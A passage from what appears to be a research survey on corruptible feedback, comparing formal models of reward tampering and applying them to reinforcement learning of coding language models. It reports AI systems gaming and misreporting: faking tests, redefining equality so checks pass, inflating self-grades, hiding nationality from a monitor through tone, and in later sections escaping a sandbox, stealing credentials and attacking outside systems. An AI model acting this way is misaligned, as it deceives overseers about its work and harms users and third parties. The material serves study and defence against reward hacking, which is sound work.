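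That result supports the REALab finding that myopic approval prevents much of the tampering that requires preparation. Blocking the camera increases reward only later, so a myopic agent has no incentive to do it. But *MONA* does not claim to stop a single undesirable action that is immediately highly rewarded, such as throwing a register on the way to an apple. Decoupling is meant to address that case, but the evidence for its advantage in a physical simulation still depends on the two seeds in Unlock Door.

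## Other formal models of feedback an agent can influence

Besides the CFMDP, there are several other models of unreliable feedback, which differ mainly in what they hold fixed. An invented example illustrates the differences.

An assistant works for a user, Sam, for ten evenings. Each evening it either does his chores or sets up an addictive game, and Sam rates the evening once it is over. Playing once is enough to hook him for good, which changes how he rates both activities:

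| Evening | Rating by original tastes | Rating once hooked |
|---|---|---|
| Chores | 6 | 3 |
| Game | −2 | 9 |
| No assistant | 0 | 0 |

If we model this as a CFMDP and follow Kumar and colleagues, Sam's preferences before any manipulation supply the true reward. Ten evenings of chores are then worth 60 and ten evenings of the game −20. But Sam rates each game after playing it, so the assistant observes a total of 90 for the game and 60 for chores. Once he is hooked, the corruption function raises the rating of the game by 11 and lowers the rating of chores by 3. The guarantee for decoupled approval doesn't cover this case because the corruption is different for the two activities.

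### Reading incentives off a diagram

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) represents such problems as causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

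In the diagram for Sam's assistant, one chain of arrows runs from tonight's action through the state of the house to the reward, and another runs from the same action through Sam's tastes to the reward. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Changing Sam's tastes can be such a goal only because the second chain exists.

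A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. The same diagram could describe both Sam and a user whose ratings never changed. To tell whether the agent would gain by getting Sam hooked, one also needs the probabilities and rewards.

Everitt and colleagues also use the rule that if every path from a node to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that node is to make it more informative about something else.

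The diagrams separate two kinds of tampering that a CFMDP combines in its corruption function. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, such as by getting Sam hooked or by editing the file that stores a model of his ratings. In input tampering, the rule stays the same but receives false information. For example, the assistant might show Sam a list of chores it claims to have finished but never did.

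The modeller still has to define tampering. For reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues ask for a list of conditions under which the designer expects the reward function to match the intended one, such as nobody interfering with its source code. The agent tampers if it violates any of these conditions.

### Scoring the future by today's reward function

One remedy for reward function tampering is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs. Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at time t. At step k, an ordinary agent plans to maximise the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, so it gains if a later Θₜ assigns higher rewards. An agent using current-reward-function optimisation instead maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which scores every future state by the reward function in force at step k.

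On the first evening, this assistant scores all ten evenings by Sam's original tastes. Chores total 60 and the game totals −20, so the 9s Sam would give once hooked don't lead the assistant to choose the game.

But the assistant repeats this at every step, so if Sam's tastes change, its plans change too. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling this. A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) foresees that a new reward function would redirect its later actions, so it tries to preserve the present one. It would keep the game out of the house, but it might also keep out a friend who could interest Sam in something new. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if today's function will govern all its later choices, so it has no reason to protect or change that function.

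Their example is a small grid in which the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent receives a correction if it steps on the user's square, and it can itself change the rewards for rocks and diamonds by stepping on two other squares.

| Agent | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard | makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
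| TI-considering | avoids the user and the two squares, and gathers rocks |
| TI-ignoring | doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |

The TI-ignoring agent's success depends on the user standing on the direct route through the grid, because the agent has no reason to make a detour to receive a correction.

The proofs also assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is plausible for a file on a server but false for a person's tastes, because a hooked Sam may stay up all night playing no matter what the assistant does. The guarantee therefore applies more naturally to a stored model of Sam's ratings than to Sam himself.

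Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's proposal to address input tampering by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An assistant that has left the bills unpaid knows this, so a fake list wouldn't increase its reward. The proposal works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. Sam can't read the assistant's beliefs when he fills in his form, so this remedy suits automated rewards better than human ratings.

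### Ratings as evidence about a fixed goal

An assistant could also treat ratings as evidence about what Sam wants, as the CR agent does in a corrupt reward MDP. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. The payoffs depend on a fixed parameter θ that only the human can observe. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns about θ from the human's behaviour.

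In such a model, Sam's ratings affect the reward only through the assistant's later decisions. Under assumptions like the earlier ones, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the assistant's only reason to influence the ratings is to learn more from them. They acknowledge the risk that it might still question Sam more aggressively than he would like.

The assistant can also hook Sam by accident and then misread the result. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that he has always preferred games, then tries the game once and gets a high rating. If it assumes that people who prefer games rate them highly 90% of the time and other people 10% of the time, the probability rises to 50%. A second high rating raises it to 90%. If it instead assumes that the game hooks everyone who tries it, a high rating is equally likely whether or not Sam already preferred games, and the probability stays at 10%.

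The assistant can't learn from more ratings which assumption is right, because it never observes θ. The designer has to supply the likelihood, the probability of each rating given what the user truly wants. One suggestion is to assume the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of the intended task, but Everitt and colleagues object that this doesn't describe a user whose feedback the agent has corrupted. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) relaxes the assumption of rationality and reduces the complexity of the computation exponentially, but the robot still needs some model of how the human behaves.

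An analysis based on a CFMDP requires only a class of corruption functions narrow enough for one algorithm to handle them all, and does not need such a likelihood.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) applies the Bayesian approach to a reward function written by a designer. The robot treats this function as a proxy and infers what the true reward might be. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the likelihood assumes designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment.

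Suppose the assistant's makers tested their scoring formula only in homes without games. The formula is then good evidence about the value of chores but poor evidence about that of games. An assistant that recognises this uncertainty can plan to avoid games. However, the makers write the formula before the assistant acts, so the assistant cannot change it by getting Sam hooked on games.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that the proxy reward is independent of the environment given the true reward. These models describe feedback that is wrong from the start, so they are more about gaming than tampering.

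### Steering what the agent learns

Suppose the assistant asks Sam once whether he prefers chores or games, and then pursues whichever he names. If it asks before he has played, he says chores, and it can earn a reward of 6 an evening. If it asks afterwards, he says games, and it can earn 9. The assistant knows both answers in advance, so it can choose its own goal by choosing when to ask.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a reward-learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it expects to end up with, averaged over the possible outcomes. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can only discover. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

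The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who accepts the answer. The child's beliefs about the parents determine what kind of process this is:

- If the parents are sure to agree, asking reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If the mother is sure to say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable.
- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent says banker half the time. The process is unriggable, but whenever the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career.

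An unriggable process can still reward the wrong behavior. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange for the rewards to be swapped without changing which side it plays. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the swap rewards the agent for losing, which is much easier than winning.

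An agent in a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose banking is worth 10, medicine is worth 1, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career follows. The child asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 from asking the father. But asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career. The paper proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would produce this kind of sacrifice.

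The same paper tests Q-learning agents on a small grid with two parents, a pile of money worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. For comparison, a counterfactual agent pursues the career that the mother would recommend if a fixed default policy were in control. The paper assumes her recommendation is correct.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
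|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | asks the mother although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

A counterfactual version of Sam's assistant would pursue the preferences he would have reported if nobody had switched it on, so it can't change them by getting him hooked. According to Everitt and colleagues, the designer doesn't need to give such an agent a likelihood, provided that the agent can learn how the user's feedback arises and that the same process operates in the actual and hypothetical worlds. However, the agent may ignore a real change of mind if Sam would not have changed his mind without the assistant.

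This is part of a wider conflict between protecting a goal and being able to correct it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concedes that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

One advantage of this approach over the CFMDP is that it defines rigging without referring to a true reward, so a designer doesn't have to decide what Sam ought to want before checking whether the assistant can steer its own learning.

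### When tastes change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) does not assume a fixed true reward. Its dynamic reward MDP (DR-MDP) includes a set of possible cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything in a person that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any action, including actions taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. An agent's actions can change both the world and θ.

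Sam has two cognitive states, original and hooked. The best policy is chores every evening according to his original tastes and the game every evening according to his hooked tastes. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if, as here, no policy is best according to every reward function that could arise.

Deciding which policy is best overall requires choosing an objective. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table applies each one to Sam's case.

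| Objective | Tastes that score each evening | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | his tastes as that evening begins | game every evening (79 against 60) |
| Final reward | his tastes after the last evening | game every evening (90 against 60) |
| Initial reward | his original tastes | chores |
| Natural shifts | the tastes he would have had without the assistant | chores |
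| Constrained real-time | his current tastes, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | chores |
| Myopic | his current tastes, ignoring later evenings | chores |
| Privileged reward | whichever tastes the modeller considers correct | depends on the modeller |
| ParetoUD | both, and the result must be at least as good as inaction by each | up to seven evenings of the game |

Under the real-time objective, the first game scores −2, so hooking Sam is worthwhile only if the assistant plans for at least four evenings. A standard learner in the CFMDP would hook him even if it planned for just one evening, because in that model he gives his rating after the game has taken effect. How well myopia protects users therefore depends on when they give feedback. Carroll and colleagues also describe cases where a longer horizon helps. For example, clickbait attracts attention today but loses a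 website its users' trust, and a myopic system would not take that loss into account.

ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. Among those, it rejects any policy if another is better for some version and no worse for the rest. Carroll and colleagues worry mostly that it is too cautious, since inaction may be the only policy that passes. In Sam's case it is too permissive. Three evenings of chores and seven of the game score 4 by his original tastes, because the assistant's useful work makes up for the harm of the games, and 72 by his hooked tastes. Both scores are better than the 0 for inaction.

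Initial reward works well for Sam but not for everyone. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it optimises those preferences, it may keep encouraging the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial wishes makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he is miserable.

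### What a choice of true reward commits the modeller to

Kumar and colleagues use idealised preferences from before any manipulation, so the modeller must assume an untouched baseline and treat later departures from it as corruption. If the true reward is what Derek wanted at the start, his complaints as a poet count as corrupt feedback, and the assistant that ignores them receives the maximum score.

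The word "idealised" lets the modeller avoid this problem by saying that Derek's idealised preferences would have taken his later misery into account. But the modeller then has to supply a true reward that Derek never expressed. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is a privileged reward.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could access such a reward function. One would have to either infer it from biased and inconsistent feedback, which takes an accurate model of human bias, or put the person in an ideal state of mind that nobody can reach. This objection is more serious for Bayesian models, where the agent has to learn the true reward, than for the CFMDP, which uses the true reward only to evaluate the agent.

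They also question whether a person has a single true reward function. If not, then when a person gives feedback over a long period, there is no true feedback for the observed feedback to differ from, and the CFMDP's definition of tampering doesn't apply.

A modeller who chooses the DR-MDP must list the cognitive states the user might reach and say how the user would evaluate every action in each one. Several of the definitions also require her to specify what it would mean for the assistant to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change in how the user's reward function develops, compared with inaction, so piano lessons count as influence just as the addictive game does.

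The mathematics of a DR-MDP cannot determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues show this with two examples that have the same reward values. In one, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, it can nudge Diana, who is tired and on the couch, to exercise. Before being influenced, each person assigns −100 to the influence and 10 to inaction; afterwards, they assign 100 to the influence and −100 to inaction. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule based only on these values must give the same answer in both cases.

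The two models are closer than this dispute suggests. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the modeller has chosen an objective, a DR-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP whose state includes the whole history. That objective could also serve as the true reward in a CFMDP. The DR-MDP's advantage is that it lets the modeller compare objectives before committing to one. Sam's original tastes are a sensible standard for an assistant that works for him for ten evenings, but not for one that works for him for twenty years, because he would have changed in that time anyway.

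### Missing ratings

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduced a model in which the agent can't always observe its rewards in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024). A separate component, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward or a blank. Rewards the agent doesn't see still count. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling give the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task is unchanged because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

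A CFMDP can represent this if the set of possible feedback includes a blank and the corruption function sometimes returns it. A blank is much less dangerous for the assistant than a false 9, because the assistant can tell when a rating is missing. The assistant also gains nothing by stopping Sam from rating it, because unseen rewards count as much as seen ones.

A monitored MDP also lets the agent give up some reward in exchange for information. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent sees the value of a small coin and a large coin only if it has pressed a button that turns on monitoring, which reduces its reward. Many learning algorithms explore by assuming that anything unfamiliar is valuable. An agent using such an algorithm considers both coins equally promising and takes the small one because it is closer. It never presses the button, so it never learns that the large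 coin is worth more.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first finite-sample performance bound for these problems. Their algorithm converges to a minimax-optimal policy, the best one under worst-case assumptions, even if some rewards are never observable. If an assistant using this algorithm could never see a rating for the game, it would assume the worst about the game and stick to chores. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) extends the model to function approximation, so an agent can generalise from states where it sees rewards to states where it doesn't.

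This caution applies only to missing ratings. If Sam gets hooked and then writes down a 9, an agent that trusts every rating it sees will still be misled.

### Ratings falsified by an outsider

Another line of research studies an adversary who corrupts the learning data. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) covers corruption of both the rewards and the transition probabilities. Its algorithms don't require the amount of corruption as an input. Their regret is near-optimal when there is no corruption and rises gradually with the total amount.

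*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) improves these bounds for problems with finitely many states and actions. Its bound adds the amount of corruption to the regret the agent would have without corruption, whereas earlier bounds multiplied the two. Suppose a competitor falsifies 50 of the assistant's ratings over 10,000 evenings, and regret without corruption grows as the square root of the number of evenings. Ignoring all other factors, the older kind of bound gives 50 × 100 = 5,000 and the newer kind gives 50 + 100 = 150.

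Such bounds grow in proportion to the corruption, so they are uninformative when the total corruption is larger than the worst possible loss. This happens when the corruption is lasting, as it is once Sam is hooked. Over 10,000 evenings of the game, the ratings are too high by 110,000 in total, while the true loss compared with doing chores is 80,000.

### The models side by side

| Model | Source of corruption | Dependence on the agent's actions | Fixed true reward? | Kind of result |
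|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFMDP | a faulty channel between the feedback's source and the learner | yes, through the next state and the query | yes | algorithms without a tampering incentive, for restricted kinds of corruption |
| Causal influence diagrams | a changed reward function or false inputs to it | yes, along the arrows | yes, the intended reward function | proofs that certain agents lack an incentive to tamper |
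| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | human behaviour that the assumed likelihood doesn't describe | possible, but the likelihood has to account for it | yes, known only to the human | the best policy for the assumed likelihood |
| Inverse reward design | a designer's imperfect proxy | no | yes | estimates of the true reward, and caution where they are uncertain |
| Riggable and influenceable learning | a learning process that the agent can steer | yes | not needed to define rigging | conditions that rule out steering, and a counterfactual repair |
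| DR-MDP | changes in the user's cognitive state | yes, though it can also change without the agent | no | a comparison of objectives, with weaknesses found in each |
| Monitored MDP | a monitor that hides rewards | yes, the agent can affect what it sees | yes, even when hidden | exploration methods and worst-case guarantees |
| Adversarial corruption | an outside attacker | the attacker does the damage, not the agent | yes | regret bounds that grow with total corruption |

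## Language models whose training feedback can be altered

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In a typical coding task, the model receives a bug report and a copy of the software, edits files, runs commands and submits its work. A grader then runs tests, and the result becomes the reward. Unless the developer prevents it, the tests are among the files the model can edit, much as REALab's registers were in the same room as its agents.

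### A coding task as a CFMDP

| Part of the CFMDP | In a coding task |
|---|---|
| State | the bug report, the work so far, and every file and running program, including the tests and the grader |
| Action | a tool call, such as editing a file, running a command or submitting |
| True reward | whether the software now does what the user needs |
| Query | the work that the grader judges, normally whatever the model has just submitted |
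| True feedback | the verdict of an intact grader on that work |
| Corruption function | whatever a change to the grader does to that verdict |

The model may have overwritten the working copy of the grader, so true feedback has to come from an intact copy. A developer can keep a clean copy elsewhere, run both on the same submission and compare the results. This makes tampering with tests much easier to measure than tampering with a user's tastes.

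Suppose a model has to write a function that finds the median of a list, and the grader checks it with three tests.

| What the model does | Intact grader | Grader as the model leaves it | Does the function work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct function | pass | pass | yes |
| Hard-codes the three expected answers | pass | pass | no |
| Writes a wrong function and makes the tests print "passed" | fail | pass | no |
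| Writes a correct function and makes the tests print "passed" | pass | pass | yes |

Hard-coding the answers is gaming, because an intact grader accepts them. The developer can fix this by adding tests the model hasn't seen. Faking the tests is tampering, and the developer can stop it by restoring the original tests before grading. In the last row, the model alters the grader without changing the verdict, so the CFMDP's measure shows no tampering. The same alteration would still hide a mistake on a harder problem.

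Real submissions can combine gaming and tampering. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes the code OpenAI's o3 model produced when asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. The code gamed the task by searching the running program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returning it. It also tampered with the grader's timing by switching off the synchronisation needed to measure the running time.

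In another case, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison with its output returned true. It didn't edit any test files, but it changed how the grader behaved while running. A grader therefore stays intact only if it runs somewhere the submitted code can't reach.

Copied solutions are a less obvious case. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that a model working on Django, a web framework, found the published fix in the project's version history and applied it. The fix works, and an intact grader passes it. If the true reward is for working software, the model has done its task. But *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes the training of Xiaomi's family of models, objects that such a fix doesn't show that the agent worked out the repair from the bug report. On that view, the true reward depends on how the model found the fix, and copying it is gaming.

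Researchers disagree about how to classify misleading a human rater, as when a model fails to fix a bug but convinces the user that it has. *MONA* classifies sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as gaming because it treats human ratings as a badly specified reward. Kumar and colleagues would call the user's rating corrupt, as they do for the personal assistant that makes its user easier to please.

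The line between wireheading and ordinary reward hacking is not always clear. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) reserves "wireheading" for manipulating the measurement process, but its examples of ordinary reward hacking include a robot gripper that moved between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The gripper arguably manipulated the measurement.

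### What happens during training

*LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists what went wrong before its defences were in place:

| Failure | Incidence | In CFMDP terms |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the version history | 4.6–20.5% | gaming, if it copies the fix |
| Model downloads the published fix | 1.9% | gaming |
| Model edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | tampering, if the verdict changes |
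| Grader applies the correct fix itself | 2.5% | corruption without any tampering |

The last failure needs no action from the model. If the grader installs the correct fix before running the tests, the reward no longer depends on what the model wrote. Faulty installations caused the opposite error, a reward of zero regardless of the model's work. *LEGO-RL* addresses this by reporting such failures explicitly. In the terms of a monitored MDP, the reward is then unobserved rather than false, which is much less misleading.

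*LEGO-RL* withholds the tests until grading and undoes any edits to them, and *Maco-RL* isolates and restores the test files. Isolation is a simple remedy that works well against test tampering because a coding model doesn't need to change the grader's tests to do its job.

It is hard to find every weakness in an environment. *MiMo-V2.6* uses a separate "hack agent" to search each environment for leaked answers and other exploits. Its developers fix what the agent finds and run it again until it finds nothing more. The agent found many exploits that they had not observed in training, but a stronger model might find others.

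In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied what happens without such defences. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt told them to.

Both models went through three phases, and the pattern held across five random seeds:

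- In the first ten or so steps of training, the models often rewrote the tests but failed the new ones too, because their own solutions couldn't pass them.
- Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. This soon became the dominant strategy.

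The rewards explain much of this. If a model solves a problem with probability q, an honest program that compiles earns 0.5 + 3q on average, while a successful fake earns 3.5. Faking therefore earns 3(1 − q) more, which is 2.7 for a model that solves 10% of the problems and 0.3 for one that solves 90%. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to faking, but the weaker Llama model did. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models return to faking sooner.

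A more capable model therefore has less to gain from tampering on the same problems. But developers tend to give better models harder problems, which restores the advantage of tampering. Wu and Tang also acknowledge that they deliberately granted write access, and that restricting it is generally simpler than their remedy.

That remedy detects tampering from the network's internal activity and penalises it. Using pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding, Wu and Tang found a direction in this activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts. They then reduced the reward for answers that scored high along this direction. They report that this suppressed hacking more reliably than blocking the direction while the model wrote. The direction barely changed during ordinary training, but it may not stay informative once training rewards a model for avoiding it. In REALab, a detector that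 worked on existing agents failed against an agent trained to evade it.

METR suggests using a detector to find and repair faults in the grader instead of punishing the model. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) compares the two approaches across 20 training runs of a small model. Penalties either favoured deceptive explanations or punished valid solutions that the monitor had wrongly flagged. Automatically repairing the grader preserved both coding ability and the match between the model's reasoning and its code. The experiments covered only single-turn edits in Python, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours with outside services.

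### Models that grade themselves

In some training methods, a model grades its own work. If that grade is used as the reward, the model can change its reward without editing any files. A CFMDP represents this with a corruption function that discards the true score and returns the model's grade.

Africa and Ting prove that an action that always yields the maximum reward of 1 beats honest work whenever the reward for honest work has an upper bound below 1. Taking the action immediately gains at least the difference between 1 and that bound, and no future can be better than receiving the maximum reward at every later step. If honest work earns 0.2, for example, an agent that gives itself a 1 gains at least 0.8. The proof holds for every discount factor below 1, including zero, so making the agent myopic doesn't remove the incentive.

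They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- An external score sets the reward, and the model gives no grade.
- The model grades itself, but the external score still sets the reward.
- The model's own grade is the reward.

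When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an external reward and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it didn't. Tying the grade to the reward therefore added roughly 0.37 to the inflation, though some of that may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

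The remaining 0.55 is hard to interpret because Africa and Ting measure accuracy with ROUGE, which scores how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference. They attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence, but good summaries can use different words, so a model that grades a decent summary 0.7 isn't necessarily overconfident. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was near zero or negative when the grade didn't affect the reward.

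Tampering and learning the task can also go together. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still answered 75% of the questions correctly.

Africa and Ting's remedy, which they call decoupling, removes the model's grade from the reward. It differs from the decoupled approval of Uesato and colleagues, in which the agent still learns from a corruptible score.

### MONA: approval without outcomes

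The method in *MONA* trains each step on its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be later. Its two language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but the second step's reward also affected the training of the first step.

In the first experiment, the model turned a request into ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. For a function that recognises prime numbers, for instance, it could test only primes and then write code that always answers "yes". It earned a high observed reward, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent earned a lower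 observed reward but did better on those tests.

This case is hard to classify as either tampering or gaming. The model writes the tests that grade its code, so weak tests change the feedback the code receives. But writing the tests is part of the task, and there is no original grader to restore.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text alone. In the data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

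The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more sceptically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then used that tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent's score was close to the best possible without using nationality.

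The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. *MONA* gives the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts thought was a blunder during a 2016 match but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. *MONA* therefore doesn't recommend the method for current systems, where better monitoring should be enough. Designers can let the agent look a few steps ahead. In the Camera Dropbox grid world, this helped when the overseer's estimates were noisy, but looking too far ahead led the agent to block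 the camera again.

Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action that the agent takes, so training still rewards an action that corrupts its own score. MONA doesn't need to assume that corruption affects all queries equally, but it requires approval that doesn't depend on what happens after the action.

An experiment with the loan task shows why. The researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned. *MONA* describes this way of computing approval as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The experiment doesn't test the algorithms of Uesato and colleagues, though, because their supervisor is supposed to judge a query without running it.

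### Where the mapping fits badly

In a CFMDP, feedback can arrive at every step, but a coding model often receives a single reward after many tool calls. If each call counts as an action, a myopic learner gets no useful feedback on any call before the last. If the whole attempt counts as one action, myopia gives no protection, because the model edits the tests and benefits from the edit within the same action. This was the case for Wu and Tang's models, which could write a program and fake its tests in a single answer.

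A single reward for a whole answer is also imprecise feedback. GRPO, the algorithm in Wu and Tang's experiment, generates a group of answers to each problem. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three honest answers fail and earn 0.5 each, while a fourth fakes the tests and earns 3.5. The fourth answer's advantage is about +1.7, which applies to every word in it, including any honest work. Each honest answer's advantage is about −0.6.

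Decoupled approval needs scores for actions that the agent doesn't take. A test-based grader can't provide them because it has to run a program to judge it, and running o3's program would have redefined equality inside the grader. Such a query corrupts its own score, a case that the guarantee excludes. The grader would have to run each queried program in isolation, but then the feedback would be secure even without decoupled approval. A supervisor who reads the program without running it avoids this problem, though she may misjudge what the program does.

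Many graders are language models, which can be inaccurate as well as insecure. Suppose a grader raises a submission's score because a comment in it claims that experts have verified the code. Nobody has altered the grader, so comparing it with a clean copy would show no difference. The higher score can be described as accurate feedback from a bad grader or as corrupt feedback from a good one. In a CFMDP, the uncorrupted score is correct by assumption, but here there may be no such score. METR expects a similar problem wherever a judge decides the reward, because a model can learn to convince the judge instead of doing what the user intended.

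### Behaviour that carries over beyond training

The CFMDP describes an agent that learns from feedback, but a model can continue to show behavior it learned in training after the feedback stops. METR notes that o3 never received its evaluation scores as rewards, and it interprets the model's cheating as evidence of what o3 learned in training.

METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function there, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. The true rates may be higher on both sets, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

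Misunderstanding does not fully explain this cheating. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on one task. Even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR concedes that the scenario was somewhat contrived.

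Earlier evidence came from training that researchers had deliberately constructed, such as a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues in which tampering was rare. Wu and Tang cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), among others, for evidence that reward hacking can escalate into broader misalignment.

A larger experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found much more severe behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the company's large Opus class on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a training run without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking.

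In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. This makes the training a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hackable environments from the effect of more reinforcement learning in general.

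The result bears on the dispute between Turner and Cohen about whether trained agents pursue reward. The model's written reasoning was strongly directed at satisfying the grader, which counts against the view that training only strengthens habits. But Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself. On Cohen's argument, a sufficiently advanced agent would be expected to do both. The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader.

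Similar evidence comes from an incident outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

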